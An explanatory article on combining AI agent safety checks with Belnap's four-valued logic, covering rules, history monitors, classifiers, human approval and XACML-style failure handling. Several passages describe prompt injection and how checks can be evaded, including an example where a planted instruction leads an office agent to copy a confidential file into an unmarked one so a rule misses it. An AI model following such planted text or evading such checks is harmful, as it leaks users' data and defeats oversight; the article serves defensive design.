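# No Opinion and Conflict: Four-Valued Logic for Combining AI Safety Checks

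## Why are yes and no not enough when several checks judge one action?

In four-valued logic, a statement can be true, false, neither or both. The philosopher Nuel Belnap developed the best-known version. Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, applied it to computer security, where a system often has to merge access rules that different people wrote for different purposes. Such rules leave some requests uncovered and contradict each other on others. Developers of AI agents now have much the same problem. Before an agent sends an email or deletes a file, several rules, monitors and classifiers may check the action, and somebody has to decide how to combine their results.

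### Agents, tool calls and checks

An AI agent is a software system in which a general-purpose AI model can act as well as write. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual design, in which ordinary software surrounds the model and lets it operate tools such as a calendar, a search engine or a code interpreter. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the details, for instance `send_email` with a recipient, a text and an attachment. The surrounding software reads the request and carries it out.

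Nothing happens in the outside world until the tool runs, so developers put safeguards just before that step. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, is one of several that propose this. It describes a wrapper around the tool.

The wrapper intercepts each call, runs its tests in order, and either lets the call through or sends the agent down a recovery route. It runs outside the model, so text that an attacker plants in a web page or document the model reads cannot switch it off. Such planted text (a prompt injection) can override a rule that a developer writes into the model's instructions, such as "always ask before deleting".

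A check is any rule, monitor, classifier or reviewer that judges a proposed action before it takes effect, and its verdict is the result it returns. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) points out that people have fewer chances to intervene before an agent's mistake does harm, so checks matter more for agents than for chatbots.

### Four kinds of check

A rule tests a fixed condition on the call, such as whether an address is on a list. It gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a rule that requires the browser's agent to get the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones. The rule identifies these sites from a plain list. But a rule covers the cases its author thought of and contributes nothing on the rest.

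A history monitor takes into account what the agent has already done. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to email a summary of a vendor's document. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outsider. The email tool's name is not enough to tell whether the resulting call is safe. The call may be harmless if the text draws only on a public document, but it is dangerous if the text draws on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. Their system, FORGE, therefore records which messages and files may have influenced each later step, and a short rule blocks any outgoing message that may have been influenced by both untrusted and sensitive sources.

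A classifier, often itself a language model, estimates how risky a call is. It can handle cases that no rule's author foresaw, but it sometimes stops a harmless action (a false alarm) or lets a dangerous one through (a miss). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for the classifier in the company's coding agent. A quick first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of 52. A slower second stage re-examines only the actions that the first stage flagged. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases, but the direction of the change follows from the design, because the second stage can release actions that the first stage flagged but does not check the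 ones it missed.

The last kind of check is a person. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 production systems. A person who sees the whole context can exercise judgement that no rule captures. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that human approval is not enough on its own, because a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review, so another part of the system has to choose which requests need a person's review.

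People also stop reading permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown one clearly dangerous command per session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them more careless than developers at work. People do say no to questions that seem worth their time. Claude Code's users, for example, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

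Each kind of check has blind spots, so it makes sense to use several. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tried this on a scripted workflow that repairs a computer system after an incident and then reports on it. A history monitor required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair. A second monitor inspected the destination and text of outgoing reports. Each monitor alone let through a different two of the six unsafe requests. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe requests. The test shows that checks can cover each other's blind spots, but because Ferrando constructed the requests, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

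Commercial agents already combine several checks. Claude Code uses permission rules and a classifier, and falls back on the user. Chrome's agent uses a site list, a separate model that vets each proposed action, a scanner for planted instructions, and user confirmation for purchases and messages. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, most actions stay inside a sandbox (a restricted area in which the agent may act freely), and a second agent reviews requests to step outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which the reviewer received 720 and denied seven.

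### An office agent and three emails

Suppose an office agent wants to email a file to an address outside the company. Four checks judge the call.

- The partner rule grants if the recipient is a listed partner, and is otherwise silent.
- The confidentiality rule denies if the file is marked confidential, and is otherwise silent.
- The payment rule concerns only payments, so it is silent on every email.
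- The leak classifier scores the email between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to a leak. It grants below 0.2, denies above 0.8, and is silent in between.

The checks are deliberately designed to give no opinion in some cases. The partner rule is meant to permit mail to partners, not to forbid mail to everyone else. A missing confidentiality mark is weak evidence that a file is harmless, because people forget to mark files. A classifier with a single cut-off at 0.5 would grant permission at a score of 0.49 and deny it at 0.51, although the two emails look almost equally risky.

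Here are three requests, with the verdict of each check.

| | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | listed partner | unknown | listed partner |
| File | unmarked | unmarked | marked confidential |
| Leak score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partner rule | grant | silent | grant |
| Confidentiality rule | silent | silent | deny |
| Payment rule | silent | silent | silent |
| Leak classifier | grant | silent | silent |

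Request A looks fine because two checks favour it and none opposes it. Request B has no evidence either way. This case also arises in real deployments. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, for example, describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Request C has evidence on both sides, since the recipient is a partner but the file is confidential.

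### Turning silence into yes or no

Ordinary logic has two values and two obvious ways to combine them. Under AND, the email goes out only if every check returns yes, while under OR, one yes is enough. Neither can handle a check that doesn't return an answer, so a programmer must first decide whether to count a missing answer as yes or no. Combined with the choice of AND or OR, that gives four possible schemes.

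| Silence counts as | Combination | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | AND | allow | allow | block |
| no | AND | block | block | block |
| no | OR | allow | block | allow |
| yes | OR | allow | allow | allow |

If silence counts as yes and the checks are combined with AND, request C is stopped, as it should be, because the confidentiality rule returns no. But request B gets four yeses and is sent just as A is, even though its address is unknown and no check actually returned yes. The same would happen to any kind of action that the checks' authors had not foreseen.

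If silence counts as no and the verdicts are still combined with AND, the harmless request A is blocked. Its verdicts become yes, no, no, yes, and a single no is enough to block it. Adding the payment rule blocks every other email too, because the rule doesn't apply to email and so is always silent on it.

Engineers face a similar choice when a check gives no usable answer. A fail-open system permits the action, and a fail-closed system blocks it. Engineers mostly use these terms for crashes and timeouts, whereas the payment rule is working correctly. Even for a timeout, a plain no can mislead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex reports a reviewer's timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

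OR with silence counted as no handles A and B sensibly but allows C, because the partner rule returns yes and the confidentiality rule's denial counts the same as the payment rule's silence. Deleting the confidentiality rule would not change the result for any email. The remaining scheme, OR with silence counted as yes, allows every email because the payment rule always counts as a yes.

A programmer might reply that the checks can have different defaults. The partner rule is meant to approve emails, so it could count as a no when it gives no answer. The confidentiality and payment rules are meant to reject emails, so they could count as a yes when they give no answer. An email would then go out if the partner rule or the classifier approves it and neither of the other two rules rejects it. If the classifier also counts as a no when it gives no answer, this handles all three requests correctly,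 sending A and holding back B and C.

If the leak score of request A rises to 0.9, the partner rule still grants the request, the other two rules still don't deny it, and the email is sent despite the classifier's denial. To prevent this, the programmer has to enter the classifier a second time, among the checks that can block a request, where the absence of a denial counts as yes. The program then records separately whether the classifier granted the request and whether it denied it. These two answers can combine in four ways, so the fix abandons two-valued verdicts. Palumbo and colleagues make this structure explicit in FORGE, where a policy can derive "allow" and "deny" separately for the same action, and a default applies when it derives neither.

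Even the repaired formula returns the same no for B and for C. An action must either happen or not happen, and some guards output only that decision. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines a state tracker, a rule verifier, a threat score and a referee, and outputs allow or deny. A plain no becomes a problem when it is used as input to something else. Suppose head office runs a further check, which recognises the unknown recipient in request B as a new customer and grants the request. If the two results are combined with AND, the office's no blocks the email, even though the office had no evidence against sending it. For request C, the office's no does rest on an objection, and head office would want to know that before overruling it.

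Bruns and Huth found the same two gaps in access control. Early systems listed the requests to permit and denied all others, so policy writers could not state a prohibition explicitly. Once rules can both permit and forbid, several may apply to one request and disagree, or none may apply. A combination of checks therefore needs "no opinion" for cases like request B and "conflict" for cases like request C, in addition to grant and deny.

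## What are the four values, and how do they combine?

Belnap arrived at the same four values while working on a different problem. In 1977 he set out a logic for a computer that answers questions from a database built by several people. Panti explains in *Multi-valued Logics* that each contributor is usually reliable but sometimes wrong. The computer may therefore hold one report that a statement is true and another that it is false, and it has no report on many statements.

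*Belnap's logic and conditional composition* (Ponse and van der Zwaag, 2007) describes how the computer answers. It replies "true" if at least one source has asserted the statement and none has denied it, and "false" in the reverse case. It replies "both" if one source has asserted the statement and another has denied it, and "none" if no source has done either. Belnap called the first two answers "told true" and "told false", according to *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024). The values describe what the computer has been told, not how the world is, so "both" can mean that two people disagree about whether an email is safe to send, even though the email can't be both safe and unsafe.

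The four-valued logic appeared in print around 1977, in papers by Belnap and J. Michael Dunn. Logicians now call it Belnap-Dunn logic, or first-degree entailment (FDE). Omori and Wansing (2017), in *40 years of FDE*, trace an earlier form to Belnap's unpublished doctoral dissertation of the late 1950s and credit the truth tables to Timothy Smiley.

### Why ordinary logic breaks down

In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a single contradiction. Suppose the database contains both "this email may go out" and "this email may not go out". These can be used to prove an unrelated claim, such as "the payroll file is public". Since the email may go out, the statement "the email may go out or the payroll file is public" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the email may not go out, so the other part must be true and the payroll file is public, and the same steps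 would also prove that the file is secret.

In *Multiple-Valued Logics for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Arieli (1999) concludes that classical logic is useless for inconsistent data, which is very common in large databases.

Belnap's logic blocks the last step. A report that the email may not go out doesn't cancel the report that it may. The "or" statement can be true because of the email alone, so we can't conclude anything from it about the payroll file. The computer still has contradictory information about one email, but its other answers are unaffected.

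### Two bits for each verdict

In ordinary logic, "false" means "not true". Dunn's version gives each kind of statement one condition for being true and a separate one for being false. For instance, "P and Q" is true when both parts are true, and false when at least one part is false. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) describes the result as two independent classical valuations, one for truth and one for falsity.

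For safety checks, the statement is "this action may go ahead", and a verdict on it is a pair of bits. The first bit is 1 if there is evidence for permitting the action, and the second is 1 if there is evidence against permitting it.

| Verdict | Symbol | Bits (for, against) | In Belnap's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant | t | (1,0) | told only that it is true |
| deny | f | (0,1) | told only that it is false |
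| no opinion | ⊥ | (0,0) | told neither |
| conflict | ⊤ | (1,1) | told both |

The programmer who tried to repair the two-valued formula for the office agent ended up with the same two bits for the leak classifier.

A single check can return a conflict, although none of the office agent's four checks does. In *Bilattices Are Nice Things*, Fitting (2002) gives the example of asking a group of people about a statement. Some call it true, some call it false, some decline to answer, and some have reasons for calling it both. Similarly, a human reviewer who finds a good reason to send an email and a good reason not to would return a conflict.

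### Two ways to rank the verdicts

Write a verdict as (p, n), where p is the bit for and n is the bit against. The truth order ranks verdicts by how permissive they are. A verdict moves up when it gains evidence for or loses evidence against:

(p₁, n₁) ≤t (p₂, n₂) if p₁ ≤ p₂ and n₂ ≤ n₁.

Deny ranks lowest and grant ranks highest. No opinion and conflict both lie between them, and neither ranks above the other. Going from no opinion to conflict adds both evidence for granting, which is a step up, and evidence against it, which is a step down.

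The knowledge order ranks verdicts by how much evidence they contain, whichever way it points:

(p₁, n₁) ≤k (p₂, n₂) if p₁ ≤ p₂ and n₁ ≤ n₂.

In the knowledge ordering, no opinion is at the bottom, conflict is at the top, and grant and deny are in between, with neither above the other. "Knowledge" is a loose name for this ordering, because a conflict contains more evidence than a grant but is less useful to someone who has to decide.

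The four verdicts don't form a single scale from deny to grant, because neither no opinion nor conflict ranks above the other. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) shows an error this can cause. The paper applies Belnap's values to strategic conflicts and grades each move as definite, credible or possible. Every credible move should also count as possible. An earlier version set each grade as a minimum level in the truth order, with contradictory evidence as the minimum for "credible" and no evidence as the minimum for "possible". As a result, a move with contradictory evidence counted as credible but not as possible. Kato fixed this by listing the acceptable values for each grade. For the same reason, a program that allows "anything at least as permissive as no opinion" will exclude conflicts.

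### The operators

Each order gives two ways to combine a pair of verdicts. The meet is the highest verdict that ranks at or below both, and the join is the lowest verdict that ranks at or above both.

The meet in the truth order, written ∧, can have evidence in favor only if both inputs do, since otherwise it would not rank at or below both of them. For the same reason, it must have evidence against if either input does. So ∧ applies AND to the first bits and OR to the second bits, which is Dunn's condition for "P and Q". The same reasoning gives the rest of this table.

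| Operator | Evidence for, if | Evidence against, if |
|---|---|---|
| x ∧ y (truth meet) | both inputs have it | either input has it |
| x ∨ y (truth join) | either input has it | both inputs have it |
| x ⊕ y (pooling) | either input has it | either input has it |
| x ⊗ y (agreement) | both inputs have it | both inputs have it |
| ¬x (negation) | x has evidence against | x has evidence for |
| −x (conflation) | x has no evidence against | x has no evidence for |

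Pooling is the join in the knowledge order, and agreement is the meet. Fitting calls agreement "consensus" and pooling "gullibility", because a gullible person believes everything they hear, even contradictions. Agreement keeps only the evidence that both inputs share. If one classifier grants an email and another denies it, they share no evidence, so the result is no opinion, the same as when neither classifier has an opinion.

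These are the full tables for ∧ and ⊕.

| ∧ | grant | deny | no opinion | conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **grant** | grant | deny | no opinion | conflict |
| **deny** | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| **no opinion** | no opinion | deny | no opinion | deny |
| **conflict** | conflict | deny | deny | conflict |

| ⊕ | grant | deny | no opinion | conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **grant** | grant | conflict | grant | conflict |
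| **deny** | conflict | deny | deny | conflict |
| **no opinion** | grant | deny | no opinion | conflict |
| **conflict** | conflict | conflict | conflict | conflict |

Both operators give the same result whatever order the checks run in, and repeating a verdict changes nothing. Pooling therefore doesn't count votes, so nine grants and one deny make a conflict, just as one grant and one deny do.

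Negation swaps the two bits, so grant becomes deny, deny becomes grant, and no opinion and conflict stay as they are. It is useful when a check answers the opposite question. For example, if a scanner looks for evidence that an email is a leak, negation turns its answer into a verdict on sending the email. No opinion should stay unchanged here, because a scanner with no evidence either way about a leak has none about sending. The two main operators behave differently under negation. *Bilattice-Based Squares and Triangles* lists the laws ¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊕ ¬y and ¬(x ∧ y) = ¬x ∨ ¬y, which differ because pooling (⊕) treats evidence for and against alike, whereas ∧ favours denials.

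Conflation (−) is less intuitive. It leaves grant and deny unchanged and swaps no opinion with conflict. Fitting describes it as a switch to a default position, in which people count as approving if they did not object before. Since only grant and deny stay the same, a verdict x is conclusive exactly when −x = x.

### The three emails again

The office agent's requests give these results when all four checks go into a single operator.

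| | Verdicts (partner, confidentiality, payment, leak) | ∧ | ∨ | ⊕ | ⊗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | grant, no opinion, no opinion, grant | no opinion | grant | grant | no opinion |
| Request B | no opinion from all four | no opinion | no opinion | no opinion | no opinion |
| Request C | grant, deny, no opinion, no opinion | deny | grant | conflict | no opinion |

Only pooling gives three different results: a grant for A, no opinion for B and a conflict for C. These are the correct verdicts according to the earlier discussion.

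Under ∧, request A doesn't get a grant, although two checks support it and none opposes it. One silent check is enough to cause this, because grant ∧ no opinion is no opinion. The payment rule is silent on emails, so it alone keeps every email from getting a grant. Two-valued AND had the same problem when silence counted as no, but the problem is milder here because the result is "no opinion", which nobody will mistake for an objection.

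Under ⊕, a check with no opinion doesn't change the result, because combining (0,0) with any pair by OR leaves that pair unchanged. The payment rule therefore has no effect on emails, and the partner rule's grant stands. The same goes for groups of checks. On request B, head office's grant combines with the office's "no opinion" to make a grant. On request C, a grant from head office would leave the conflict in place, including the confidentiality rule's objection.

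The truth join ∨ does lose that objection, as two-valued OR did, because evidence against survives ∨ only if every check has it.

The operators differ because they combine different things. In Belnap's logic, ∧ joins two separate statements into one, such as "the legal department approves, and so does the account manager". If the account manager has approved and the legal department has not replied, the joint approval is still open, so grant ∧ no opinion = no opinion is a sensible result. Kato uses ∧ this way, for scenarios that are feasible only if every option in them is. Pooling merges several reports about one statement, as Belnap's computer does with its sources. The office agent's four checks all report on whether this email may go out, so pooling suits them better. A developer who needs every check to approve can use ∧, but should then leave out any check that doesn't apply to the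 action.

Request B gets the same verdict in every column, and this holds more generally. If every input is no opinion, any formula built from ∧, ∨, ⊕, ⊗ and ¬ also gives no opinion, because each operator turns (0,0) into (0,0). Such a formula therefore can't produce a grant or a denial without evidence from at least one check.

### Why conflict ∧ no opinion is deny

One entry in the table for ∧ surprises most people. If one input is a conflict and the other is no opinion, the result is a plain deny, although neither input was one. The bits show how it comes about:

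(1,1) ∧ (0,0) = (1 AND 0, 1 OR 0) = (0,1).

The silent input removes the evidence for, because ∧ requires that from both sides. It doesn't remove the evidence against, because ∧ needs that from only one side. Ponse and van der Zwaag suggest thinking of the conflict as a true answer and a false answer given at the same time. Combined with silence, the true answer vanishes and the false answer remains. In symbols, conflict is grant ⊕ deny, so

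(grant ⊕ deny) ∧ no opinion = (grant ∧ no opinion) ⊕ (deny ∧ no opinion) = no opinion ⊕ deny = deny.

Ponse and van der Zwaag give three requirements that fix Belnap's whole table. The operators must agree with ordinary logic on true and false. Extra evidence in an input must never remove evidence from the result. And x ∧ y = x must hold exactly when x ∨ y = y. Together, these requirements make deny ∧ x equal deny for every x.

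The odd entry, conflict ∧ no opinion, then follows in two steps. First, deny ∧ no opinion is deny. Adding evidence to the first input until it becomes conflict can't remove the result's evidence against. Second, conflict ∧ deny is also deny. Taking evidence away from the second input until it becomes no opinion can't give the result any evidence for. Only (0,1), which is deny, meets both conditions.

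In practice this can produce a misleading record. Suppose a developer pools the partner rule and the confidentiality rule, which gives a conflict on request C, and then joins the payment rule to the result with ∧. The payment rule returns no opinion, so the log shows a denial. The email isn't sent, which is probably the right outcome, but the log no longer shows that the partner rule granted the request. Whether safety checks should work this way at all is open to objection. The corresponding result for ∨ is worse, since conflict ∨ no opinion is grant. A check with no opinion then erases the evidence against the request and turns an unresolved conflict into permission.

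### Bilattices

The four verdicts with their two orders are the smallest interesting example of a bilattice, a structure Matthew Ginsberg introduced for use in artificial intelligence. Ginsberg (1986), in *Multi-Valued Logics*, observed that extensions of ordinary logic tended to add two kinds of truth value, one for intermediate degrees of truth and one for intermediate degrees of certainty, and proposed a lattice for each. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a meet and a join. The usual reference for bilattices is Ginsberg (1988), *Multivalued logics*.

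Bruns and Huth, following Ginsberg, define a bilattice as a set with two orders and a negation. Each order must make the set a complete lattice, in which any collection of elements, not only a pair, has a meet and a join. The negation must reverse the truth order, preserve the knowledge order, and undo itself when applied twice. The four verdicts meet this definition. For example, swapping grant and deny reverses the truth order but leaves the amount of evidence in each verdict unchanged.

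This definition connects the two orders only through negation, but Fitting uses a stronger condition. A bilattice is interlaced if ∧, ∨, ⊗ and ⊕ each respect both orders, so that raising an input in either order never lowers the result in that order. Suppose somebody removes the confidentiality mark from the file in request C. The confidentiality rule goes from deny to no opinion and the pooled verdict goes from conflict to grant, so both become more permissive. Without interlacing, withdrawing an objection could in principle make the pooled verdict stricter. Not every bilattice is interlaced. Craig (2012), in *Beyond FOUR*, cites a seven-element bilattice that Ginsberg used for default reasoning, where a system draws conclusions that it may later withdraw.

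Fitting also describes a general way to build interlaced bilattices, which is to pair a scale for evidence in favour with a scale for evidence against. Two one-bit scales give the four verdicts. If evidence against can instead be absent, weak or strong, there are six values, and a leak classifier could report weak evidence against a request. These six values have no negation, because negation swaps the two entries and the scales no longer match. If both scales run from 0 to 1, each verdict consists of a degree of belief and a degree of doubt. Another version replaces the bits with sets of people. With rules in place of people, the verdict on request C would name the partner rule on one side and the confidentiality rule on the other.

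Arieli and Avron (1998), in *The Logical Role of the Four-Valued Bilattice*, show that the four values play a role among bilattices similar to the one that true and false play among Boolean algebras, the structures behind ordinary two-valued logic.

### Implication, and what the other operators cannot do

In ordinary logic, "if a then b" means "not a, or b". This reading fails with four values because, as *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) points out, a and "not a, or b" can both be true without b being true. For example, if a is a conflict and b is a deny, then "not a, or b" is also a conflict. Both a and "not a, or b" then contain evidence for, but b does not.

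Bou and Rivieccio (2013), in *Bilattices with Implications*, study a logic by Arieli and Avron that adds implications of its own. Bruns and Huth use an implication written a ⊃ b, which they define by cases:

a ⊃ b = b if a is grant or conflict, and a ⊃ b = grant otherwise.

For example, grant ⊃ deny is deny, while no opinion ⊃ deny is grant. The failure above no longer occurs, because a ⊃ b is b whenever there is evidence for a. But policy writers should be careful with the second example, where the implication produces a grant from a check with no opinion. None of the operators in the earlier tables except conflation can do that.

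That unusual behaviour also makes ⊃ useful. Ponse and van der Zwaag prove that the functions expressible with ∧, ¬ and the fixed values conflict and no opinion are exactly those that respect the knowledge order. A rule that turns no opinion into deny and leaves grant unchanged does not respect it, because no opinion is below grant but deny is not. Deny-overrides, which pools the verdicts and then turns any conflict into deny, does not respect it either, because adding an objection to a grant changes the result to deny and loses the evidence for granting. A developer who wants either rule therefore needs an operator that breaks the knowledge order, and Bruns and Huth include ⊃ in the core of their policy language so that such rules can be written.

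## What should "no opinion" mean?

Belnap's computer answers "none" for only one reason, but a check on an AI agent can fail to grant or deny an action for at least five. A program that stores all five as "no opinion" will sometimes send an email it should have held back.

### Five kinds of silence

| What happened | Example from the office agent | Record it as |
|---|---|---|
| The action is outside the check's scope | The payment rule receives an email | no opinion |
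| The check looked and was unsure | The leak classifier gives a score of 0.5 | no opinion |
| The check crashed, timed out or lacked an input | The file server doesn't respond, so the confidentiality rule can't read the mark | a failure, with the verdicts that were still possible |
| Nobody asked the check | The software skips the leak classifier to save time | the same as a failure |
| The check looked and found nothing wrong | The confidentiality rule reads the file's label and finds no mark | grant or no opinion, depending on how much a clean result proves |

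The payment rule is the simplest case, because it would have no evidence about an email however long it ran. An unsure classifier can also return no opinion, provided its evidence is too weak for either verdict. Pooling then leaves the decision to the other checks. The log should still record why each check returned no opinion, because someone reviewing request B may want to look into the classifier's doubt but can ignore the payment rule.

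A check that failed might otherwise have denied the request. Suppose the file server times out on request C, where the recipient is a partner and the file is confidential. If the confidentiality rule's failure counts as no opinion, the pooled verdict changes from conflict to grant, and the confidential file goes out. If failures count as denials instead, the harmless request A gets a conflict whenever the server is slow, and the log shows a denial that no check issued.

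Skipping a check is harmless if its verdict couldn't change the result, for example because the pooled verdict is already a conflict. Otherwise, a skipped check leaves the same uncertainty as a failed one. Configuration mistakes can also cause checks to be skipped. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for access rules, lets an administrator load policies without naming the one where evaluation starts. The system then returns "NotApplicable" for every request, as it would if it had evaluated the policies and none covered the request.

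A clean result is harder to classify, because its value depends on how often the check would have noticed a problem. Anthropic's two-stage classifier passes 99.6% of harmless actions and 17% of dangerous ones, so a pass is about six times as likely for a harmless action as for a dangerous one. That is real evidence in the action's favour. Suppose, however, that employees mark only half of their confidential files and none of their ordinary ones. A missing mark is then only twice as likely for an ordinary file as for a confidential one. If the confidentiality rule treated a missing mark as a grant, request B would go out to an unknown recipient because nobody had marked the file.

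### How XACML separates them

The standards body OASIS made part of this distinction in XACML, a widely used language for access-control policies. An XACML system answers each request with Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. Each rule has an effect (Permit or Deny), a target that describes the requests it covers, and usually a further condition. If the target matches and the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. If the target doesn't match or the condition is false, it returns NotApplicable. If an error prevents the system from evaluating the target or the condition, the rule returns Indeterminate.

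In XACML, the office agent's confidentiality rule would have the effect Deny and the condition that the file is marked confidential. It returns NotApplicable for an unmarked file and Indeterminate if the file server is down, so the failure on request C can no longer be mistaken for "no opinion". But NotApplicable still covers both a rule that is irrelevant to the request and a rule that checked the request and found no problem.

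Version 3.0 of the standard also records what a failed rule could have returned:

- Indeterminate{D} means that it could have returned Deny but not Permit.
- Indeterminate{P} means that it could have returned Permit but not Deny.
- Indeterminate{DP} means that it could have returned either.

This helps because many failures can't change the result. Suppose the partner rule fails on request C while the confidentiality rule denies it. The partner rule could only have permitted the email, and under deny-overrides a permit can't undo a denial, so the system can safely return Deny. If the confidentiality rule fails instead and the partner rule permits the email, the missing answer could have been a denial, so the combination has to stay undecided.

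The same approach works for a whole policy whose target the system can't evaluate. The system works out what the policy's rules would give, then changes a Permit to Indeterminate{P} and a Deny to Indeterminate{D}. NotApplicable stays as it is, because the policy would have contributed nothing whether or not its target matched. The extra detail is only used internally, and the final response contains a plain Indeterminate. The 2026 draft from OASIS keeps the same four answers and this split.

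XACML leaves some of the consequences to whoever builds the component that enforces the decision. A deny-biased component allows only requests that receive a Permit. A permit-biased one blocks only requests that receive a Deny, so it allows requests that receive NotApplicable or Indeterminate. For a third type, the standard doesn't define what happens on NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

OASIS recommends adding a policy that turns NotApplicable into Deny, and warns about web servers that treat it as Permit. The same web address can be written in several ways, for example with character codes or "/../" in the path. A rule that forbids one spelling may not match another. The rule then doesn't apply, and the server allows access to the forbidden page.

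XACML also returns Indeterminate in some cases where nothing has failed. One of its combining methods is meant for cases where exactly one policy applies, and it returns Indeterminate when two or more do, as Crampton and Williams (2017) point out in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*. Their language uses Belnap's four values for normal results and handles errors separately, with sets of possible decisions. If the system can't determine whether a policy applies, it works out the result both ways and keeps both.

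For the office agent, a confidentiality rule that can't read the mark would produce the set {no opinion, deny}. Pooling each possibility with the other verdicts on request C gives {grant, conflict}. This is accurate, since the email is fine if the file is unmarked and disputed if it is confidential. When nothing fails, every set contains a single verdict, so the method gives the same answers as ordinary four-valued evaluation.

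### Missing inputs and people who hide them

A check can run without error and still lack a fact it needs. By default, XACML treats this as "no opinion". If a request doesn't include an attribute that a rule needs, the system supplies an empty collection of values, the comparison is false, and the rule is NotApplicable. A policy author can instead mark the attribute as required, so that its absence produces Indeterminate with a "missing attribute" code. The response may then list what is missing, and the component that sent the request can add it and try again.

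The default is risky for any rule that forbids something. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. The system will let in someone who is a credit risk if the database is down or if the person has used privacy settings to withhold the information. Tsankov, Marinovic and colleagues (2014) make a similar assumption in *Decentralized Composite Access Control*. In their policy language, BelLog, the system treats any attribute it hasn't received as one that nobody issued.

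Crampton and Morisset studied the deliberate version in *PTaCL* (2011), which introduces a policy language of that name. In an attribute-hiding attack, a user withholds information to gain access that the full information would rule out. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) illustrates the attack with a rule that no Austrian member may read a document submitted by another Austrian member. An Austrian member who conceals her nationality can read such a document. Concealment is especially easy for someone with two nationalities, who can mention only the other one.

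An attacker could do the same to the office agent. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to copy the text of a confidential file into a new file and email that to a partner. The new file has no mark, so the confidentiality rule works correctly but finds nothing. The partner rule grants, and the result is a grant instead of a conflict. The attacker changed the result by removing the mark that the confidentiality rule relies on, without manipulating either rule.

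Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* compares policy languages partly by how their policies behave when a request gains information. For safety checks, a useful requirement is that removing information from a request never makes the result more permissive. The partner rule meets this requirement because hiding the recipient's partner status can only remove a grant, but the confidentiality rule fails it because hiding the confidentiality mark removes a denial.

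A developer can fix this by requiring every file to have a label, either "public" or "confidential", and treating a missing label as a missing input. The copied file then produces {grant, conflict} instead of a grant. *PTaCL* instead proposes operators that resist hiding because they treat the not-applicable decision differently from the standard operators. *PTaCL* also points out that an attribute may be missing for an innocent reason, since whoever holds the information may consider it too sensitive to share. A missing label therefore shouldn't count as proof of an attack either.

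### What happens when a check fails

Under drafts of XACML 3.0 up to revision 16, systems left out policies that they couldn't evaluate or whose authority they couldn't confirm. The committee behind XACML 3.0 at first thought this was the safest approach and expected it to make decisions stricter (Tsankov, 2016, *Access Control with Formal Security Guarantees*).

Dropping a failed policy had the opposite effect under deny-overrides. Suppose one policy grants a request and another denies it, so the correct answer is Deny. An attacker who overloads the server that the second policy depends on can make the system drop that policy, leaving only the grant. The committee changed the standard so that a failed policy returns Indeterminate.

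The attacker in Tsankov's analysis can make any request for outside information fail but can't forge an answer. This is a realistic model for many agent checks, which depend on file servers, databases and remote language models. Even this attacker can exploit error handling that looks sensible. In one of Tsankov's examples, Piet owns a resource and gives access to Ann, who then gives access to Fred. A central server keeps a list of cancelled permissions. If the server is unreachable, people who got access directly from the owner should keep it, and others should lose it unless the system can confirm their whole chain of permissions.

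The program follows this policy one link at a time. It can't confirm Piet's permission to Ann, but it keeps the permission because it comes directly from the owner. It then treats that link as confirmed, follows the chain to Fred, and lets Fred in. An automated tool found the mistake, and Tsankov reports that the researchers had not spotted it before they wrote the system out formally.

An error in one check can also cause a wrong refusal if the program then skips other checks. In another example, a web application reads several access lists and should allow a request if any of them does. When the first list fails to load, the program jumps to a default list and never reads the second, which would have allowed the request.

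Tsankov identified three ways of handling failures from the documentation of seven systems. Kerberos, a login system, can fall back on a second source, such as a local list of passwords, though this may be out of date. Six of the seven, including Cisco's network software and Red Hat's firewall, can catch the failure and switch to different rules. XACML and the Spring programming framework can also propagate the failure, passing an error value to later steps. Propagation fixes both examples above because the program doesn't replace the failure with a definite answer until the other checks have returned their results.

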